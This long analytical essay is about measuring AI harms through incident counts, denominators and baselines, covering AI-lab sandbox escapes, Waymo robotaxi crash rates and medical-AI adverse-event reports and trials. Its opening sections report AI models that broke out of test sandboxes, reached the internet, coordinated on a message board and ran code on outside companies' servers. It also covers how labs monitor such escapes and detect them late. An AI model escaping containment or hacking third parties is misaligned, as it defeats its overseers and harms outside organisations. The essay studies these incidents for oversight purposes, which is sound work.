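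Hiring an auditor by December 31 shows that a company has complied, but all six companies could meet the deadline without any model becoming safer. The auditors' findings could be much more useful, particularly if every auditor searched a random sample of a company's test records for the same things with the same tools. Differences between companies' results would then depend more on their models and containment, and less on how eager each company was to find problems.

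### Looking harder finds more

The number of break-ins a developer reports can depend on which transcripts it searches. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

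Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. (The four exclude a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing.)

With a denominator, it's tempting to calculate a rate:

| Transcripts used as the denominator | Number | Incidents found | Incidents per million |
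|---|---|---|---|
| First scan of cybersecurity tests | 141,000 | 3 | 21 |
| Flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 4 | 0.4 |
| Everything in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 0.008 |

The rate falls by a factor of more than 2,500 from the top row to the bottom, though Claude's behaviour is the same in every row. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to break into anything. As with the deleted databases, the denominator should include only runs in which the harm was possible. Here, those are the runs in which a model had both a reason to attack something and a working route to the internet. The top row comes closest to this, but it leaves out the transcripts that the first scan missed.

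The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is somewhat reassuring, but a search that misses a quarter of incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A better check would be to plant staged break-ins among the records and count how many the search finds. If it found 40 out of 50, and the staged break-ins were realistic, it would probably catch about 80% of real ones too, and 12 recorded incidents would suggest a true total of about 15.

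Without such a check, the reporting effect can occur within a single company. If its models break out ten times one year and eight times the next, but it notices three breakouts the first year and six the second, recorded breakouts double while actual breakouts fall by a fifth.

Small numbers of incidents make it hard to tell whether risk has changed, even when monitoring is perfect. Suppose a company has four serious incidents one year and two the next. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, each of the six would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and there would have been about a one-in-three chance of two or fewer falling in the second. The company could announce that it had halved serious incidents, and nobody could tell whether the drop was due to luck.

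A single incident is useful for revealing a cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their message board. This suggests that models are much more likely to look for illicit routes when they can't finish a task and have no acceptable way to give up. A developer can let models give up and measure whether they then break fewer rules on impossible tasks, without waiting for another company to be hacked.

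### Near misses and time to detection

The breach also had warning signs. OpenAI's timeline shows a model reaching the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before its models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the message board or understand how much the models' communication mattered. At least for people outside OpenAI, the May activity was a near miss. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use.

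Near misses are more common than break-ins, so changes in their rate show up sooner. OpenAI has shown that a developer can calculate such rates. It measured how often a model probed the limits of its test environment during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and the rate rose as training went on. Someone watching that figure at the time might have paused the run.

OpenAI made these measurements with monitoring software it had improved using what it learned from the breach. As with the OECD's change of classifier, older figures aren't comparable with these until someone runs the new software over the old records, which is possible only if the company has kept them. GovAI accordingly recommends specifying which data developers must preserve.

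Time to detection, the gap between the start of an event and the moment when someone notices it, is useful even when incidents are rare, because a single incident yields a figure. Arnold and Llerena list it among the things that a report should disclose, along with how long the company took to stop the event and alert those affected. It needs a strict definition, though. The same events can give quite different answers:

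| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | An OpenAI team notices such access, late May | 5 or fewer |
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | 54 |
| First code run on Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face's public announcement, 16 July | 5 |
| First code run on Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | 8 |
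| First code run on Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach, 20 July | 9 |

The 54 days seem most relevant to containing a dangerous model. The five-day figure in the first row is accurate, but noticing an incident is of limited use if the information doesn't reach the people who can act on it.

Average time to detection can also get worse because a company searches diligently for past incidents. When Anthropic discovered in August that a model had broken into a system in January, its average rose sharply, and it would have looked better if it had never found the case. One remedy is to report incidents caught by live monitoring separately from those found in later searches. An evaluator could then check whether live monitoring was catching a growing share of incidents and later searches were finding fewer, provided that the company kept searching as thoroughly.

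Delay in telling those affected is simpler to judge, because it is entirely within the company's control. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Prompt notice measures a company's behaviour and doesn't show that its model is safe, but it gives the next victim a chance to limit the damage.

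### Harm that may happen only once

All of this assumes there will be time to learn from incidents. The harms that worry some researchers most, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, may happen once or never. A government that waited for measured harm before acting would then act too late. If it also judged its rules by measured harm, it would record no such harm until the disaster happened.

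Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a version of this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect certain kinds of risk. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence, and their proposals for doing so include incident reporting.

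Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, and a new rule cuts it to 1%. That would be an enormous achievement, but the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 82% to 90%, so a decade without one would barely help anyone tell whether the rule had worked. Counting outcomes is close to useless for judging policy on this kind of harm, and it would be irresponsible to wait for a catastrophe before acting.

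This is a good argument for acting early, but developers still need to check whether the action works. In early July, after the models' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to higher access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system before evaluations resumed. These precautions were sensible, but by 8 July the models had got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board, and three days later they were running code at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had tested whether the models could still get out before it restarted the evaluations, it might have found the problem before another company was affected.

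Regulators who want to take precautions against catastrophe could ask developers how often a model escapes its sandbox in a staged attempt, what share of staged escapes the monitoring catches, and how long staff take to shut down a running model. Nobody can check these figures against past catastrophes, so regulators have to judge how closely they track the real danger. Because of that uncertainty, regulators should be quicker to act on a bad result than to relax after a good one. If a model escapes in one drill out of twenty, its developer has a reason to stop and fix the sandbox, but twenty drills without an escape don't show how the next model will behave.

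## Robotaxis: crashes per mile against human drivers

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody in the driver's seat. Robotaxis crash often enough for researchers to study the numbers. US operators have to report the crashes, and one operator, Waymo, publishes how far its cars have driven. Few other uses of AI have data on both the number of incidents and the amount of use. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in several American cities, estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. The estimate holds up well against most objections, but it is evidence about the cars, not about the rules that govern them.

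### What operators have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required crash reports from self-driving car companies since 2021, mainly to spot defects. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was running at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Reports of less serious crashes are due by the middle of the following month. Fines for late or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 a day per violation.

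Earlier versions of the reporting rule covered property damage of any amount. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turns into a car park. Since June 2025, operators have had to report property damage below $1,000 only if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash. An operator must report a $400 dent if its robotaxi reverses into a van, but not if the van reverses into the stationary robotaxi. The number of reports could therefore fall after that date, and the share in which the robotaxi hit something could rise, even if nobody drives differently.

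The new wording also leaves a small gap in injury reporting. A passenger who gets a sore neck in a crash but goes home instead of to hospital need not appear in any report. Waymo says on its safety page that operators must report every crash with an alleged injury, which isn't quite what the amended order requires. The gap matters little for serious injuries, because people who are seriously hurt go to hospital.

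The order doesn't require companies to disclose how far their cars drove. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, says that the crash totals aren't adjusted for mileage. On their own, then, they can't show how often the cars crash per mile, and counts of news stories have the same flaw. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it or makes it permanent, and Mondaq reports that the agency has announced plans to propose a permanent rule.

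### Building the human baseline

The human crash rate is harder to measure, because most records of human crashes come from the police and people don't report every minor crash. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense districts than in quiet ones.

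Waymo then corrects for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that the police learn of 68 out of every 100 injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate by almost half. Removing this correction would reduce Waymo's advantage on injury crashes only from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The comparison also depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. According to figures that Waymo cites, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The fair comparison is 3.3, because a robotaxi company counts its own vehicles and its own miles. A robotaxi fleet with an average record would appear to crash about 1.7 times as often as human drivers if it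 were compared with the 1.9 figure.

Through June 2026, the comparison came out as follows.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. The biggest improvement is at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles and Waymo had 15. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169, presumably because a robotaxi can keep its distance from the car in front but has little control over the car behind.

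The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In that study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at junctions. Waymo publishes the identifying number of each federal report it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

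### Three crashes

If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, the benchmark predicted about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and Waymo had 3. The 95% figure therefore depends on a very small count, which could have been 1 or 6 by chance.

The Poisson distribution describes this kind of luck. If a fleet averages μ crashes over a given distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!. The highest plausible average is 8.77, at which the chance of three crashes or fewer is only 2.5%. The lowest is 0.62, at which the chance of three or more is only 2.5%. These limits make a 95% confidence interval.

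| | Crashes over 271 million miles | Reduction from 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.62 | 99% |
| Observed | 3 | 95% |
| Upper limit | 8.77 | 85% |

Even at the upper limit, the reduction is large. The data would be compatible with no reduction only if Waymo's benchmark were more than six times too high.

The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark or missing cases. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as unknown until it has the report. Each additional case found to be serious would lower the reduction by nearly two percentage points.

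Three crashes are also too few to show whether the cars are improving. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over 170 million miles. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction over 220 million miles, or 47 fewer crashes, and the latest figure is 95%. The June figures imply three crashes in total, the same as in March, so the cars apparently had none in the 50 million miles between the two reports. A fleet that hadn't improved would have had about an even chance of doing the same.

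Airbag deployments are common enough to be more informative. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, Waymo's cars had 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, 83% fewer than the 78 expected from its human-driver benchmark. The reduction is now 82%, with six times the mileage and three more cities. Waymo seems to have expanded without becoming less safe by this measure, though the two totals overlap and could hide a recent change.

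### An independent check

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations, because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners. IIHS published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported human crashes, the researchers read the operators' accounts and removed robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. Waymo instead adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

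The analysis included 159 of the 736 crashes across all operators from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often.

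The comparison depends a lot on which crashes Teoh and colleagues removed. The police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes they judged unreportable. If the same share applies to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they removed, restoring that 16% would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues think they are more likely to have kept too many crashes than too few, because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable.

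The operators also write the accounts of the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the same kind of reports. Of 512 crashes in which the operator had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model classified 240 as unreportable, almost always because the written account didn't mention the police. The model also identified the self-driving car as the striking party in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. For an evaluator, the form's standard boxes are safer evidence than the operator's written account.

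### Two baselines for San Francisco

The IIHS result varies widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The two sets of human injury rates suggest that geography is also a factor.

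| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without its correction for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all the difference between Waymo's benchmark and IIHS's. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high without that correction. IIHS used the whole urban area, including its suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is fairer to its cars, but it makes the benchmark depend heavily on how well the company has modelled those streets.

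San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts across all five cities. A deliberately harsh test replaces the benchmark's San Francisco rate with the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes. The overall reduction in injury crashes would then be about 71% instead of 82%.

### What a record without deaths can prove

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Waymo doesn't report them separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

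American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same rate, r, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). To conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than r, this probability must be 5% or less:

- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.00
- n = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

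The 3 in the second line comes from the statistical rule of three. After n trials with no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, whether the trials are miles, patients or conversations.

The rule of three helps readers avoid reading too much into a record of zero crashes. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. The upper limit on the crash rate is 3 ÷ 8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone is compatible with a higher rate than human drivers have. A new operator would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate was below Waymo's overall human benchmark of 0.21.

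By June 2026, Waymo had driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but that distance assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. The calculation includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. The distance needed rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two.

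The answer here also depends on the baseline. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice RAND's figure, partly because a crash that kills one person can involve several vehicles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but a fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

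### Which drivers, which roads and which companies

Streetsblog USA considers human drivers far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". They regard the average driver and a careful driver as equally legitimate comparisons. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to compare them with the drivers it has, while an engineer deciding whether a particular crash was avoidable should compare the car with a sober, attentive driver.

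Comparing robotaxis with better drivers is hard because nobody records how many miles people drive sober, but comparing them with newer human-driven cars is easier. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. Against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern brakes and sensors in the human-driven cars made little difference. An earlier study with Swiss Re, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

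Robotaxis have the smallest advantage over human drivers in comparisons with other taxi services. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. The difference is small, but the Waymo figure covers only about a million early miles. Waymo also had to report every crash at the time, however minor, while Uber drivers may not have reported all of theirs.

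Robotaxis often drive with no one inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes above a certain severity, compared with 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the 28% to 44%, closing about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, since empty seats can't explain a fall in airbag deployments.

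The size of the reduction depends on whether empty miles are counted. If half of a robotaxi's miles carried nobody, each passenger-mile would take two miles of driving, and an 82% reduction per mile would become a 64% reduction per passenger-mile. Human taxis also drive empty, so a fair comparison would need passenger-miles for both, which neither Waymo nor the human data provides.

Quartz also relays the objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance. The benchmark comes from the same cities and excludes freeways, so the comparison is reasonable for those streets. It doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers on freeways or in snow, because the company doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison and its cities have little snow.

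Other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Jang partly gets around this by using rear-end crashes. How often other drivers run into a car depends largely on how much it is on the road, so that number can stand in for mileage. Driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them, whereas human drivers as a group strike as often as they are struck. Leaving out Waymo, the figure was 14, but the interval ran from 0 to 45. The method would also make a robotaxi that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because more drivers would run into it. It can't replace mileage data, which every operator already has.

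### Did trust follow the safety record?

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers about self-driving cars. In 2017, three-quarters were afraid to ride in one, according to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*. Automotive Fleet reports that the share who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. In early 2025, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, according to the radio station KQAK.

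Fear jumped in 2023, when Waymo had driven too few miles for its safety record to justify either that year's figure or the previous year's. Over the next two years, Waymo drove tens of millions of miles with far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but fear fell by only seven points and stayed above its 2022 level. Trust has risen since 2023, but it has followed the safety record loosely at best.

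In a 2026 survey, *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala found that 24.7% of 8,567 US adults would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. Feeling "somewhat comfortable" probably takes less confidence than trust, so this higher figure doesn't show that trust nearly doubled in a year.

The same survey suggests that riding in a self-driving car makes people more comfortable with the idea. Among the 7% who had ridden in one, 72% would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of that gap must exist because nervous people don't book robotaxis. But if riding caused the whole gap, doubling the number of riders would raise the overall share of people who are comfortable to about 28%, whether the cars had become safer or more dangerous.

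"Self-driving cars" is also too broad a category for a survey of trust. Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In the 2024 comparison with Uber drivers, Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 to 63.9 crashes per million miles, about four times Waymo's rate. A passenger could sensibly have trusted Waymo and refused to ride in a Cruise, but a survey about self-driving cars in general can't record that distinction.

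Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) described the IIHS findings as "a key milestone for earning public trust". In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, made the more useful argument that the technology should be judged by data from millions of miles instead of viral videos or unsupported perceptions of danger. If Waymo's figures are right, people who avoid its cars out of misplaced fear may travel in more dangerous ones.

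Some public attitudes don't depend on the crash rate. Three in four people in the 2026 survey wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and the same share wanted to be able to take control of the car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a robotaxi were just as likely to want both.

### How much credit the rules deserve

Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers, so they can't show what difference any rule has made. The federal order requires reports but sets no driving standard. Waymo had also driven very little without a human at the wheel before the order took effect, so there is too little earlier data for a useful before-and-after comparison.

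Rules that applied equally to Waymo and Cruise can't explain why one crashed four times as often as the other in the same city. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in their technology and in how carefully each company decided when its cars were ready. Good regulation may have encouraged that care, but nobody has measured how much.

Regulators can reduce harm by taking a bad operator off the road. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped driverless operations. In the San Francisco comparison, Waymo had driven about 1 million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000, with a combined rate of roughly 34 crashes per million miles. Without Cruise, the rate was 14. Suspending Cruise could therefore cut the robotaxi crash rate by more than half, even if the remaining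 cars drove no better than before. Cruise passengers who switched to Uber, which had 15.5 crashes per million miles, were probably safer as well.

The federal order's most certain achievement is the crash record, without which IIHS couldn't have done its study. But publishing mileage is voluntary, so an operator with a poor crash rate has good reason to withhold it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless miles separated from supervised ones. With those figures for every company, researchers could compare states' crash rates before and after they changed their permit rules. That would probably be the best available evidence of the rules' effects, since no state is likely to run a randomized trial of them.

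Smaller interventions are easier to judge. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district recorded around 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its driving software that December, which in practice meant updating it. None of the cars hit a child, so the violations don't appear in the crash rate. To find out whether the recall worked, the district could compare the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update. Waymo's records could provide the number of encounters. The cameras on the buses can provide the number of violations, and they also record human drivers' violations, which can serve as a baseline.

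## Medical AI: adverse event reports and a randomised trial

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. American records of problems with medical AI don't show how often the software is used, so researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them. The records consist mostly of reports from people who noticed a failure, and many failures of medical AI are hard to notice. In a randomised trial, Swedish researchers screened about 53,000 women for breast cancer with AI and a similar number without it, then counted the cancers that screening missed in each group. The trial provides much stronger evidence, but it took almost five years, and the software's maker has since released a newer version.

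### What adverse event reports record

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The FDA has kept the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

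Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63% of the reports, so the average of slightly more than one per device is misleading. They are a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275). Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use the products.

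The reports are also a poor guide to how serious the problems are. Only two of the 943 concern deaths, and both indicate that the device wasn't to blame. One user of the glucose monitor got a wrong reading from expired test strips, and the database recorded this as a malfunction. A system for monitoring hospital patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right staff. All 943 reports lack the location of the event, and 32% lack the date.

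Better forms would fix some of this, but the larger problem is that the system collects reports of individual events, while many AI failures show up only across large numbers of patients.

| Failure | Why a report is unlikely |
|---|---|
| The AI misses a disease | Nobody may discover the mistake, or connect a later diagnosis with the earlier test |
| Accuracy falls as the mix of patients changes | No single case shows a decline |
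| The AI makes more mistakes for one ethnic group | Someone has to compare groups to see it |
| Doctors find the AI useless and ignore it | Nobody thinks of this as a malfunction |

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. An 80% prediction is expected to be wrong for one patient in five, and any of the 70 healthy patients could be one of those, so no individual case looks like a malfunction. The cases together show that the device is badly miscalibrated.

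A missed diagnosis does sometimes reach the database. In one case, a patient's heart analysis wrongly came back negative, and the error was found only because the patient later developed serious chest pain and had a scan. The company reported an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on how their devices perform and on changes in how and where they are used. This would catch gradual failures much better than waiting for a doctor to complain.

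### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, with a recall covering three devices counted as three. Of the 182, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls are also concentrated, averaging three for each recalled device.

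Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance. This figure overstates the first-year risk, since a device that has been on sale for only ten months can't have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues allowed for how long each device had been on the market and estimated that about 3.4% had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that. The yearly risk therefore does seem highest in the first year.

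This may be partly because nearly all of the devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the product on patients first. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* states the result in its title. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

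It's less clear that the missing tests cause the recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices and found a similar raw gap. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that are software alone. After adjustment for this and other features, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device with no reported problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

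The same data gives a rough test of how well adverse event reports warn of problems. Of the 43 devices that manufacturers recalled, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or among the safety notices of 18 European countries, so those records would have given no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices. The recall count also misses problems, because Lee and colleagues couldn't include software updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

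### The Swedish trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could safely take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The women were assigned after their mammograms and didn't know which group they were in.

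In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after looking at the images themselves. Radiologists were told to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they weren't automatically following the program.

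| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

Acceptance would have been a useless measure here. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out, so a health ministry that judged the project by its 99.8% uptake could have declared it a success before anyone knew whether the AI worked.

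Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient, and finding them, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery and worry. The AI group had 68 cancers that hadn't yet invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. Both groups had the same number of the least aggressive kind, which is encouraging, but Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that some of the intermediate ones could be overdiagnosed.

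### Interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Either the radiologists missed the tumour or it grew quickly afterwards. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) says these cancers tend to be more aggressive and have a worse prognosis.

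Interval cancers are much closer than detections to the harm that screening exists to prevent, though they are not deaths. Overdiagnosis also can't improve the interval cancer rate, because finding harmless tumours raises a program's detection rate without preventing any interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cases. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

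MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. AI-supported screening passed because the confidence interval extended only to 18% worse. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no difference. In a group of 100,000 women who would have 176 interval cancers under the usual system, the data is compatible with anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more with AI-supported screening.

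The oncology site ecancer missed this distinction when it wrote that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, more accurately calls the reduction non-significant. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

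Choosing the margin is also a value judgement. A 20% rise in interval cancers would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women. A health service short of radiologists might reasonably accept that risk to halve the reading workload, but it can't decide whether to do so from the statistics alone.

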